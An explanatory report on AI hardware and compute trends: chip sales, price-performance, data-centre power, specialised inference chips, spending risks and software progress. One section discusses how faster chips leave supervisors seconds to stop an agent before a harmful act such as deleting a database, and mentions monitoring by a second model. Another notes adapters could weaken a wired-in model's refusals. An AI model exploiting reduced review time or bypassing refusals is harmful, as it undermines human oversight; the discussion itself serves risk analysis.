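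Epoch AI measures individual data centres using satellite images and permits, which help to reveal a site's power supply and construction progress. In a simplified example, a site can draw one gigawatt, and servers, cooling and other equipment use about half, leaving 500 megawatts for the chips. If each chip draws 1,000 watts, the site can power 500,000 of them, and if each does the work of 2.5 H100s, its capacity is 1.25 million H100-equivalents. A wrong guess about the type of chip can make the estimate badly wrong. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, held the record earlier, with about 1.1 gigawatts and 700,000 H100-equivalents. The current record holder, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, also has roughly a gigawatt of power but about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

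### Why the stock can grow faster than sales

Chip sales grew much faster in 2023 than they do now. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report growth of roughly 6× in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush to buy chips, and about 2.5× a year since 2024. Epoch AI's quarterly table is consistent with the 2023 figure, with entries that add up to about 91,000 H100-equivalents for the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 for the last quarter of 2023.

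The stock is the sum of all past sales, minus any chips that owners have retired, so a change in the growth of sales takes several years to work through it. In this invented example, sales jump sixfold once and then grow 2.5× a year:

| Year | Compute sold | Growth in sales | Total stock | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 2 | 6 | 6× | 7 | 7× |
| 3 | 15 | 2.5× | 22 | 3.1× |
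| 4 | 37.5 | 2.5× | 59.5 | 2.7× |
| 5 | 93.8 | 2.5× | 153.3 | 2.6× |

The stock keeps growing faster than sales until the effect of the earlier surge fades. Even if sales in the sixth year were no higher than in the fifth, the stock would rise by about 60%, and if sales fell by half, it would rise by about 30%.

Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the team fitted the trend of 3.3× a year since 2022 to quarterly sales, though the figure is usually quoted as the growth of total computing capacity. It is higher than 2.5× mainly because it includes the rush of 2023, so the two numbers do not conflict.

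Sales growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Epoch AI suggests that buyers may be between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026. But Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Their capacity was 2 million H100-equivalents, twice as much as in the quarter before. In the third quarter of 2024, all the chips in Epoch AI's table added up to less than 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

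### How much of the growth comes from spending

Training compute equals spending multiplied by compute per dollar, so their growth rates multiply too:

3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

This is close to the measured 5× a year. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the growth comes from bigger budgets and one-quarter from cheaper hardware. The match is partly coincidence, because the price-performance figure covers all AI chips sold since 2023, while the training figure covers a few large runs since 2020. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an older, similar breakdown, in which 40% of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, 33% from longer runs and 27% from better chips. More chips and longer runs cost more money, and better chips usually do too, so not all of the 27% came from cheaper computing.

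If spending on the largest run froze and nothing else changed, compute would grow only as fast as price-performance. The time needed for a tenfold increase is:

- at 5× a year: log 10 ÷ log 5 = 1.43 years, or about seventeen months
- at 1.49× a year: log 10 ÷ log 1.49 = 5.8 years

Given the confidence interval for price-performance, a tenfold increase in the performance a dollar buys could take from four and a half to seven and a half years. It could take longer, because the estimate is based on just three years of data. Epoch AI reports that performance per dollar has doubled only about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. At that pace, a tenfold increase would take more than eight years.

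These numbers help in assessing the argument that a pause in AI development would build up a dangerous surplus of hardware. If chips kept improving at 1.49× a year, the same training budget would buy about seven times as much compute after a five-year pause. Without a pause, five more years of the present trend would increase training compute about 3,000 times. A developer could spend far more after the pause than before it, but someone would have to raise that money and build the chips.

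Epoch AI calculates price-performance for each quarter by dividing the total peak performance of all the chips sold by the inflation-adjusted amount buyers paid. It multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so that switching to less precise numbers doesn't by itself raise measured performance. Peak performance is a specification, and real workloads may improve more or less than it does.

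Price-performance has improved in jumps. It rose only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then nearly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. According to Epoch AI's table of purchases, quarterly spending grew 2.7 times, from about $22 billion at the start of 2024 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, while performance per dollar rose about 2.5 times. Cheaper hardware therefore contributed almost half of the growth in computing power sold over those two years, much more than its share of the longer-term growth in training compute.

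Chips sell for much more than they cost to make. Purchases in the same table total about $196 billion for 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that the components of that year's chips cost roughly $53 billion, though for a slightly different group of companies. The difference pays for research, other costs and profit, and much of it goes to Nvidia. Stronger competition or weak demand could therefore make computing power cheaper quite quickly, with no advance in engineering. Google and Amazon already pay less by designing their own chips. Epoch AI counts those chips at what the two companies pay their suppliers, so its figures show more computing power per dollar than an outside customer would get.

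### Room for more AI agents

The number of AI agents that the world's chips can run has grown faster than the chips' total arithmetic capacity. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6× in the year to mid-2026, while capacity for 8-bit operations grew 2.6×. Both figures count all the chips sold to date.

Agents put unusual demands on hardware. An agent repairing a program may read files, run a test, look at the result and try again dozens of times. At each step the model needs everything that came before, so the stored record of the work grows very long and can fill a chip's fast memory. Operators then move some of the record to slower memory or other chips, as SemiAnalysis explains, and fetch it back when needed. A chip that multiplies very quickly can still run agents poorly if it has too little memory or slow links.

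For this reason, Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, built an index that compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as on FLOP/s, then combined it with the sales data to estimate the capacity of the whole stock. A hypothetical fleet shows what the result implies about newer chips. If an operator has 100 old chips and adds 64 new ones, each with 2.5 times the arithmetic speed of an old one, total arithmetic capacity rises from 100 to 260. For agent capacity to rise from 100 to 460, each new chip must do about 5.6 times as much agent work as an old one.

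Li expects the pace to slow. Much of the gain came from replacing one generation of hardware with another, and memory bandwidth on a single chip has improved slowly for two decades. The 4.6× figure is also an estimate of what the chips could do on a particular kind of workload, and nobody has counted the agents actually running.

Even so, the finding affects the overhang argument, because an estimate of future AI workers based only on FLOP/s would have missed more than half of the past year's increase. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated the number of future agents from expected production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory attached to AI chips. They worked out how many chips the memory would allow and how many agents each chip could run. The chips produced over two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the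 best models available in October 2026, or billions using cheaper ones. At that scale, agents could easily work more hours than all the knowledge workers in the United States, though an hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

Those chips will be in use. *Is a compute crunch coming?*, also from Epoch AI, estimates how many tokens the world's chips could produce. It assumes that all 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of world capacity at the end of 2025, are running one strong open-weight model. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the analysis found that supply is growing 3–4× a year and demand about 10×, though the two are hard to compare directly. If demand is growing that fast, a company that wanted to run millions of copies of a much better AI system would have to take chips away from paying customers,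 and many of those customers would notice.

### Memory, packaging and electricity

Chip production can grow only as fast as its slowest step. In late 2025 that step was probably making high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the most expensive component of an AI chip. Only Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make much of it, and a Micron executive called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry. The same companies supply memory for phones, cars and games consoles, so AI demand raised prices in those industries too.

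Memory and processors then have to be joined in a single package, with connections dense enough to carry data between them at high speed. Most of this work, called advanced packaging, is done by the Taiwanese company TSMC, which also makes nearly all the processors. Analysts sometimes treat TSMC's packaging capacity as a ceiling on production. Early in 2025, according to You and colleagues, Morgan Stanley used this method to predict that Amazon would get 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year. The actual number was probably about 2 million. Such forecasts can be too low because suppliers can expand capacity during the year or give one customer a larger share.

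The chips in Epoch AI's sales data would draw more than 10 gigawatts of electricity at full load, and the sites that house them need roughly twice as much. Chip efficiency is improving, but not fast enough to hold power demand steady. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 from 2020, a gain of about 1.3× a year. If the compute of new chips grows 2.5× a year, the power they need still almost doubles each year. In Epoch AI's set of more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, the performance of the leading machines grew 2.5× a year, while their power needs and hardware costs doubled each year.

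Large data centres take about two years to build and need local consent, which is getting harder to get in the United States. *Data centers reach the ballot in ten governor races* (Linford, 2026) reported that 13 states would host 70% of the data-centre capacity planned for 2028. Ten of those states were choosing governors in November 2026, and nine candidates for governor wanted to pause new construction.

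### Can the spending continue?

Most of the growth in training compute comes from spending, so investors may be able to slow it faster than any shortage of parts could. The largest cloud companies spent $156.1 billion on capital projects in the first quarter of 2026, about four times as much as three years earlier, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Their spending grew about 1.6× a year, far below the 3.5× for training costs. Spending has grown faster at the AI developers these companies build for. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

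Much of this money has yet to come in from customers. According to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic Commits $895BN. Quarterly Revenue* (2026), Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, and at that rate it would take 13 years to bring in $895 billion. Revenue is still rising fast, but quarter-over-quarter growth fell from 144% to 47%.

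Investors became much more nervous in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq share index fell 2.9% after Amazon revealed capital spending of more than $77 billion in one quarter, over twice its cash flow (Linford 2026, *Nasdaq falls 2.9% as AI buildout risk shifts to suppliers*). Nvidia was discussing whether to guarantee a customer's loans. In early November, after US votes on data centres, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost about $1.8 trillion in value, according to a headline in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford 2026). The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., December 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...*).

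A fall in share prices does not by itself cancel chip orders, and companies like Amazon can pay for many chips out of their own income. Developers that rely on new investment are more exposed. If they had to hold their budgets steady, the growth of the largest training runs could drop towards the 1.49× a year that comes from cheaper hardware. The number of agents that existing chips can run would not fall. The chips' owners might rent them out more cheaply, which would help smaller developers and others with modest budgets, including people who want to misuse AI.

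Production records do not yet show whether the slump has reduced output, because Nvidia's latest accounts in Epoch AI's sales series end in July 2026, three months before the worst of the falls.

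## Tests of new chip designs: faster and more specialised hardware

Because memory speed has lagged behind arithmetic speed, several companies have designed chips that keep a model's weights inside the processor or build a single model into the circuits. The fastest chips generate thousands of tokens per second for one user. Most published speeds come from the makers, though independent testers have measured some.

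### How memory limits the speed of an answer

Because the chip rereads the model's weights at each step of writing, usually once per token, a simple division often gives the top speed of a single answer:

steps per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per step

For example, a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. Microsoft's Maia 200 chip can read 7 terabytes (TB) per second, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, so it could read those weights 100 times a second. Nvidia gives a bandwidth of 150 TB per second for its Groq 3 chip, which would be enough to read the weights about 2,100 times a second. Faster arithmetic would not raise either rate.

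Many large models read only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion weights but uses 49 billion for each token (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026, *AgentX*). If each weight takes half a byte, a step reads about 25 GB, though the operator still needs 800 GB of memory to hold the whole model. In speculative decoding, another technique, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one step. When the predictions are right, reading the weights once produces several tokens.

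### Memory inside the processor

Groq 3 is fast because its memory is SRAM, which sits on the processor next to the arithmetic units. SRAM takes up a lot of chip area, so little of it fits on a chip. Each Groq 3 chip has 0.5 GB, while Nvidia's Rubin GPU has 288 GB of separate memory with a bandwidth of 22 TB per second, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia Groq 3 LPU and Groq LPX racks join Rubin platform*.

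A 70 GB model therefore needs at least 140 Groq 3 chips. If each chip holds a few of the model's layers and the chips work in turn, each takes 3.3 microseconds to read its share, and all 140 take just under half a millisecond. That again gives about 2,100 steps a second. If the chips split every layer and read at the same time, the memory limit rises to 300,000 steps a second, but delays in sending messages between chips keep the system far below that.

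Nvidia sells the chips in racks of 256, called LPX. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI services, tested one rack on Google's Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion parameters, using an input of 100,000 tokens. The rack produced 3,400 tokens per second. Cerebras, the next fastest, produced 882 under the same conditions, according to Pixel Magazine's *Groq 3 da Nvidia dispara tokens* (2026), which adds that the price and the performance on much larger models were still unknown. Nvidia published the result the day before it presented the chip at a conference, where it gave a figure of 11,000 tokens per second for one rack on the same model, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026). The conditions may have differed, and the independent figure is safer to use.

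Cerebras makes a single chip from a whole silicon wafer, the disc that other companies cut into dozens of chips. Each wafer-sized chip has 44 GB of SRAM, so large models still need several. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters, takes up about 500 GB at half a byte per weight, so it needs at least 12 wafers. Cerebras ran it at 981 tokens per second in May 2026, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model*. For the larger Kimi K3, Cerebras used 59 wafers and reported 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second, according to SnipVote's *Cerebras Deploys Trillion-Parameter AI Models* (2026), a machine-written summary of the company's account. Each wafer draws 15 kilowatts, according to heise online, so 59 would draw almost 900 kilowatts.

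The company also runs a fast version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for selected customers. Er (2026) reports in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* that it generates up to 750 tokens per second, 11 times the speed of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Cerebras timed the two models on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. GPT-5.6 Sol took about 11 hours and Fable 5 about 78. But two models may write very different amounts of text to answer the same question, so this does not isolate the effect of the chip. A better comparison is between the fast and standard services running the same model. When Cerebras ran GPT-5.6 Sol on both for GDPval, a set of professional tasks, the fast service finished 5.6 times sooner.

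Chips from the start-up d-Matrix do more of the arithmetic in or near the memory, partly to save the energy spent moving data. They are hard to compare with the others on realistic work. Quilici and colleagues built a public benchmark by replaying 393 real coding sessions with AI agents on more than 1,000 chips, but in August 2026 all of those chips were Nvidia or AMD GPUs.

### Splitting the work between chips

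Processing a prompt mainly requires arithmetic, while generating an answer mainly requires memory bandwidth, so an operator can use a different kind of chip for each. In Nvidia's system, Rubin GPUs process the prompt and the LPX rack does most of the work of generating the answer. The GPUs also handle attention, the part of generation that uses the stored record of the conversation, because long records would quickly fill the LPX rack's small SRAM.

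Combining LPX racks with GPUs is up to five times faster for each user than using GPUs alone, according to Nvidia. But ServeTheHome points out that the more work the LPX racks take on, the fewer tokens the whole system produces per unit of electricity. GPUs are still the most efficient choice when users can wait, so a provider would use the faster chips for customers who pay extra. SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please* reaches a similar conclusion about SRAM machines in general. daily.dev's *Nvidia slaps Groq into new LPX racks for faster AI response* mentions prices of up to $45 per million tokens.

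Amazon is pairing its Trainium 3 chips with Cerebras wafers in a similar way, so the idea does not depend on one supplier. But designs are still changing quickly. In September 2025 Nvidia announced a chip called Rubin CPX to speed up reading prompts. By March 2026, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Everything We Know*, Nvidia appeared to have dropped that plan in favour of a rack that speeds up writing responses.

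### A chip that runs one model

Taalas, a Canadian company, goes further and builds the weights into the transistors, so the chip never has to fetch them. Its first chip, HC1, runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic, the company's chief executive, reports that HC1 generates 17,000 tokens per second for one user, uses a tenth of the power of conventional systems and costs a twentieth as much to build.

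Journalists at heise online tried the public chatbot and reached almost 16,000 tokens per second, which supports the claim about speed but not those about power and cost. The chip stores most weights with 3 or 6 bits, and Bajic acknowledges that this makes the answers somewhat worse. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* reports a simulated speed of 12,000 tokens per second for DeepSeek R1, a model more than 80 times larger, spread over many chips.

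| System | Model | Tokens per second for one user | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 17,000 | Taalas |
| Taalas HC1 | Llama 3.1 8B | Almost 16,000 | heise online |
| Cerebras | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,936 | Artificial Analysis |
| SambaNova | Llama 3.1 8B | 916 | Artificial Analysis |
| Groq (earlier chip) | Llama 3.1 8B | 609 | Artificial Analysis |
| Nvidia H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | About 230 | Nvidia |
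| Groq 3 LPX | Gemma 4 31B, long input | 3,400 | Artificial Analysis |
| Cerebras | Gemma 4 31B, long input | 882 | Artificial Analysis |
| Cerebras | GPT-5.6 Sol | Up to 750 | Cerebras |

AMD announced in August 2026 that it was buying Taalas, subject to regulators' approval. Taalas's next chip, HC2, is for models of about 20 billion parameters, according to CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026). Models of that size are still far smaller than the leading ones.

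Optical, neuromorphic and quantum computers are much further from this kind of use. Optical chips, which calculate with light, and neuromorphic chips, which imitate the electrical pulses of nerve cells, have run image-recognition networks and small language models. Most public demonstrations have used models with millions of parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Quantum computers have handled only toy machine-learning problems. Any of these technologies could improve suddenly, but no one has yet shown that they can run a leading language model, so they deserve little weight in estimates of AI capacity over the next few years.

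### Machine speed and human review

People read at about six tokens per second, so more than 300 people would have to read at once to keep up with a system that writes 2,000 tokens per second. Full review was already impossible at ordinary speeds. Er's comparison implies that Fable 5 writes nearly 70 tokens per second, more than ten times human reading speed.

Faster chips can leave a supervisor less time to stop an AI agent. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 tokens between the first sign that something is wrong and a harmful action, such as deleting a database. The supervisor has 100 seconds to notice and stop it if the agent writes 100 tokens per second, but only five seconds if it writes 2,000. Real agents also spend time waiting for websites to respond or programs to run, and a faster chip does not shorten those waits.

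Faster hardware also means that human checks add proportionally more to the time a task takes. If a task takes 56 minutes on the standard service, a five-minute check by a person adds about 9%. With the 5.6-fold speed-up that Cerebras measured, the task takes ten minutes and the same check adds 50%, so a company in a hurry would have a stronger reason to drop it.

Faster chips also have some benefit for oversight. An OpenAI researcher whom Er quotes used to wait a couple of minutes for a task and now gets the result before turning to something else. A person who is still paying attention may be more likely to notice a mistake. Operators can also have a second model check the first at the same speed and require human approval only for actions that are hard to undo. This seems more practical than asking people to read faster or sample more text, but it depends on the second model catching the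 first one's mistakes.

Faster chips also strengthen the argument that a large stock of hardware could make AI progress sudden, because they speed up sequential work, which running more copies of a system cannot do. If matching one second of human work takes a thousand passes, as in Davidson's toy calculation, a system running at 100 passes a second works at a tenth of human speed, and one running at 2,100 works about twice as fast as a person. A chain of reasoning that took the slower system weeks could then take the faster one a day or two.

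### Easier to restrict, harder to repair

A chip with one model built in would appeal to people who want to limit AI, because its owner cannot use it to train a new system or run a more dangerous one. A company or government could approve a model and sell chips for it without adding to the buyer's general computing power. Such chips would also reduce the risk of a hardware overhang, because their owners could not switch them to a better model when one appeared.

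The restriction is weaker than it looks, because HC1 accepts low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour. Developers use them to teach a model a new style or subject, but a malicious owner could use them to weaken the model's refusals. A chip maker could require a digital signature on every adapter, but control would then depend on the security of the signature as well as on the wiring.

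Wired-in models are also harder to repair. When users find a way round the safeguards of an ordinary model, the developer can retrain it and replace the file the same day. An adapter or an outside filter may fix some faults in a wired-in model, but changing the main weights requires a new chip. Taalas says it can produce one in two months. The owner would then have to buy and install it, while the old chips went on working. One company can switch off every affected chip in a data centre, but if people had such chips in millions of robots or phones, many would probably never replace them.

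### Why single hardware measures fail

A single figure is a poor way to compare different kinds of chips, as the LPX rack shows. The rack can perform up to 315 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, about as many as 160 H100s. Its memory bandwidth matches that of about 1,750 Rubin GPUs, but its 128 GB of memory is less than half that of a single Rubin GPU. An analyst who used only one of these figures to estimate how many AI agents the rack could run would probably be badly wrong.

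Common statistics can also omit a chip entirely. Analysts often track the bandwidth of high-bandwidth memory, which Groq 3 does not have. US export rules also rely on arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, so the choice of measure has legal effects.

Even for similar chips, specifications don't show how much software affects performance. AMD's MI355X has 1.5 times as much fast memory as Nvidia's B200. In one test by Quilici and colleagues, using DeepSeek V4 Pro, the two chips were level on performance per dollar until August 2026, when engineers improved the B200's software and it moved ahead. On another model, Qwen3.5, Nvidia's hardware did more than 20 times better than AMD's at one demanding speed, a gap too large to predict from the specifications.

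One proposal is to model each type of chip separately rather than look for a single trend. Analysts would record what holds each design back in its architecture, manufacture and use in data centres, and update the forecast when a company removes an obstacle. Cerebras, for example, needs TSMC to mass-produce connections across a whole wafer. Groq has to fit more SRAM on each chip and link many chips together, and GPU owners lose much of their capacity to low utilisation. Tracking these obstacles would help analysts anticipate jumps that a smooth curve misses.

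Tracking every chip design from the factory to the data centre would take a lot of work, and it is unclear who would use the results. Forecasters and regulators often need a total, and the results of separate models cannot be added together without a common unit. GPUs and similar chips will probably still supply most AI compute until 2028, so the existing trends may be adequate until then.

A rival proposal keeps a universal measure but bases it on information theory, counting how much each operation reduces uncertainty about the result. An operation that always gives the same answer scores zero. A 64-bit result, which selects one of 2⁶⁴ possibilities, can score much higher than a 4-bit result, which selects one of 16. This allows fairer comparisons between chips that use different number formats, and it could extend to optical and neuromorphic hardware. However, a chip's score depends on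 the data it processes, so a specification sheet could list only a maximum, which brings back the problem of peak figures. The measure also leaves out how long a user has to wait.

Direct measurements are probably more useful for judging risk, such as how many tokens per second a system produces with a given model, how quickly each user gets them and what they cost. Li's index for comparing chips on agent workloads is a step towards such measurements. Testers would have to repeat the measurements often, because the models and software change within months.

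### How far AI shortens chip design

If AI can do more of the engineering, new designs could arrive faster, starting the chip-technology feedback loop. Nvidia has already sped up one design task, redrawing standard cells. These are small ready-made circuits that do simple jobs such as combining two signals, and designers build a chip largely out of them. Each time a factory introduces a new manufacturing process, engineers have to redraw the library of 2,500 to 3,000 cells. PC Gamer's *Not that we should be at all surprised* reports that this used to take eight people about ten months, according to Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist. A program called NVCell now does it overnight on one GPU.

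NVCell learns by trial and error. According to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, it receives a reward each time it fixes a violation of the manufacturing rules and a small penalty for every step. Its cells match or beat those designed by people on size, power use and speed. Neowin's *Nvidia just two AI GPUs can do better chip design* reports that an earlier version needed two GPUs for a few days and left 8% of the cells for people to finish. The task suits AI unusually well because a computer can check every attempt against fixed rules. Dally also said that another Nvidia program designs arithmetic circuits that are 20% to 30% better than human designs.

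These are Nvidia's own accounts, and saving 80 person-months on one task does not bring a chip to market ten months sooner. Several teams work on a chip at once, for as long as two years, according to NVIDIA's *Silicon Volley*. The slowest part is verification, in which engineers check that the design does what it should. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*, AI helps with this, but Nvidia still has to emulate its designs and run experiments, and Dally said AI was "a long way" from designing a chip without people. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, expects AI to cut the whole design cycle from about 18 months to weeks.

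Manufacturing would still take months. Building up an advanced chip's layers takes hundreds of steps, usually over three months or more, before packaging and testing. Taalas can make a chip for a new AI model in two months because only two of the chip's more than 100 layers have to change. Nvidia presented Groq 3 in March 2026 and announced full production in August, five months later. If AI cut design from 18 months to one and production still took five, the total would fall from 23 months to six, so an 18-fold speedup in design would make the whole cycle only about four times as fast.

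Better verification could also shorten the factory stage. When engineers find a serious error only in the finished chip, they have to correct the design and repeat much of the factory process.

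## Controlled experiments: training and running AI with less hardware

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, a forum post from August 2020, an ordinary desktop computer from 1994 could have played about as well with 2016 chess software. Better software can therefore partly substitute for better chips. It is harder to say how far this holds for modern AI, which needs a great deal of computing power for training as well as for use.

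### New chess programs on old computers

The chess experiment simulated a 1994 computer and other slower machines by limiting how many positions a program could examine during a game. Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs of its type, played 10,000 games against slowed-down versions of itself and against older programs. The author then used published speed tests to match each limit to a processor and a year.

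Kasparov's chess rating was about 2,850 Elo points. The chess program Stockfish scored around 3,400 at 2019 speeds and fell to Kasparov's level at 68 million instructions per second, slightly fewer than the 70 million a 1994 Intel 486 chip could run. The gap between new and old software at its widest equaled slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or 100 to 1,000 times as much compute. The gap narrowed on even slower machines because no program can do much with so few calculations.

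The simulation left memory unchanged, although many computers in 1994 had less. A larger problem is that Stockfish's programmers improved it by playing new versions against old ones on fast modern machines. Programmers in 1994 could not have run so many test games. The experiment shows what software an old computer could have run, which may be far better than any software people could have developed on it.

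Neural networks also adapted less well to old hardware. The neural-network chess program Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to reach 3,000 points on a simulated 1990s machine. A large network might not have fitted in such a machine's memory.

The reverse experiment runs an old program on a new computer. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, offered prizes for it in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, while noting that chess is not the most relevant subject for future AI. Chess is still useful because it has a long history and a consistent measure of performance. hippke (2021), who also ran the first experiment, took up the request in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, running Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, against Stockfish 13 on a rented server. Rebel drew 18 of the 1,911 games and won none.

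From these results, hippke estimated that about 200 times more compute had raised Rebel's rating by 274 points. The full gap between Rebel on a 1994 computer and Stockfish on a 2020 one was 1,215 points, so hardware accounted for 23% of it and software for the rest. From 2013 to 2021, hardware accounted for 30% to 50% of the improvement, depending on the rating list. Hardware's share is not fixed, because each doubling of compute adds fewer points than the last.

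Studies of other fields have found a larger role for hardware. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) looked at fields including chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, and attributed 49–94% of the improvement to computing power. Hernandez and Brown cite a 2013 review by Grace, which found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50–100% as large as gains from hardware in several fields. Grace thought these figures were optimistic, partly because people pay more attention to problems where progress is fast.

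### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

For language models, the most detailed experiments are in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. To find out which inventions had made training more efficient, Gundlach and colleagues removed them one at a time from a small Transformer and measured how much more training compute it needed to predict text equally well.

Most of the inventions had little effect. A newer activation function, the formula that determines how strongly each unit responds, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. Changes to the learning-rate schedule, which controls the size of the corrections at each stage of training, made a difference of less than 5%. A better method of calculating the corrections reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87.

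The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four inventions gave an expected combined gain of 3.43×, but when the team removed all four together, the difference was only 1.33×. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in a Model T.

The team then compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time and keeps a running memory. They trained both kinds at a range of sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters up to 29 million for the largest Transformer. An LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as much to match one trained with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. In a revised version of the study, the factor rises from 7.9 to 29, which supports the same main finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training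 run.

Such a gain helps big spenders most. In the original measurements, compute rose 30-fold and the Transformer's advantage about fourfold, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplied the advantage by about 2.6. If that pattern continues, a company with 100 times a newcomer's compute gets 6.8 times as much benefit from switching to Transformers:

| | Newcomer | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 1 | 100 |
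| Gain from switching to Transformers (example) | 100× | 680× |
| Effective compute, measured in LSTM terms | 100 | 68,000 |

Both companies have the same published invention, yet the leader's advantage in effective compute has grown from 100-fold to 680-fold. Growth in hardware can therefore look like progress in software. If developers had kept their budgets small after 2017, they would have gained much less from the Transformer, and analysts would have recorded slower software progress.

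To estimate the effect at realistic scales, the team extended their curves to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which they took as the frontier in 2025, although the largest known run used over 2,000 times more. At that scale, they estimated a total gain of about 21,400× over an LSTM. Switching to Transformers contributed 846×, and Chinchilla scaling, which better balances model size and data, contributed nearly 10×. All the other inventions together contributed only about 2.5×.

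The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers a factor of more than a million. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 GPUs, which is very little hardware by AI companies' standards. For 2023 compute budgets, the original version gave a total gain of 6,930× and the revised version gives 3,360×. If the difference between the two curves' slopes were 25% smaller or larger, the revised figure could range from 485× to 35,860×. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale up Transformers, and LSTMs might do better with similar effort. The experiments are good evidence that some gains grow with scale, but the size of those gains at the frontier is still very uncertain.

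Scale-dependent gains also make the measured rate of software progress depend on the baseline algorithm. The team imagined a series of modern Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twice that of a plain Transformer. A company that already uses Transformers cannot switch from LSTMs again, so past growth measured against LSTMs is a poor guide to how much more efficient its next model will be.

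### How fast is software improving?

Most estimates of software progress come from observing released models, because nobody has repeated these experiments at the scale of a leading company's training run. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) gives a range of 3× to 60× for the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. At 10× a year, a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ next year.

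Analysts have two main ways to estimate software progress. They can track the least compute a model needs each year to reach a fixed level of performance. Or they can fit a statistical model to many AI systems and attribute to software whatever improvement compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares the second approach to the way economists estimate productivity, as the part of economic growth that labour and capital do not explain.

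Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, collected the main estimates. They come from two studies Ho co-authored (2024 and 2025), one by Scher (2025), and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025).

| Study | Central estimate, per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3× | 2–40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6×, 10× or 20×, depending on the method | 2–400× |
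| Scher | 20× | 2–200× |

These ranges are wide partly because data is scarce. Many compute figures are secret, and models soon reach the top score on benchmarks, which can then no longer measure improvement. With so few models to compare, one unusual pair can distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Compounding that fivefold monthly gain over a year would give a factor of more than 200 million.

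The statistical models can also go wrong by assuming that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. The companies with the most compute may also have the best methods. A model that ignores this can attribute improvements that came from skill to compute, or improvements that only a few laboratories made to the passing of time. Ho made this assumption in the 2024 study and accepts Whitfill's criticism that the true rate could be up to nine times slower.

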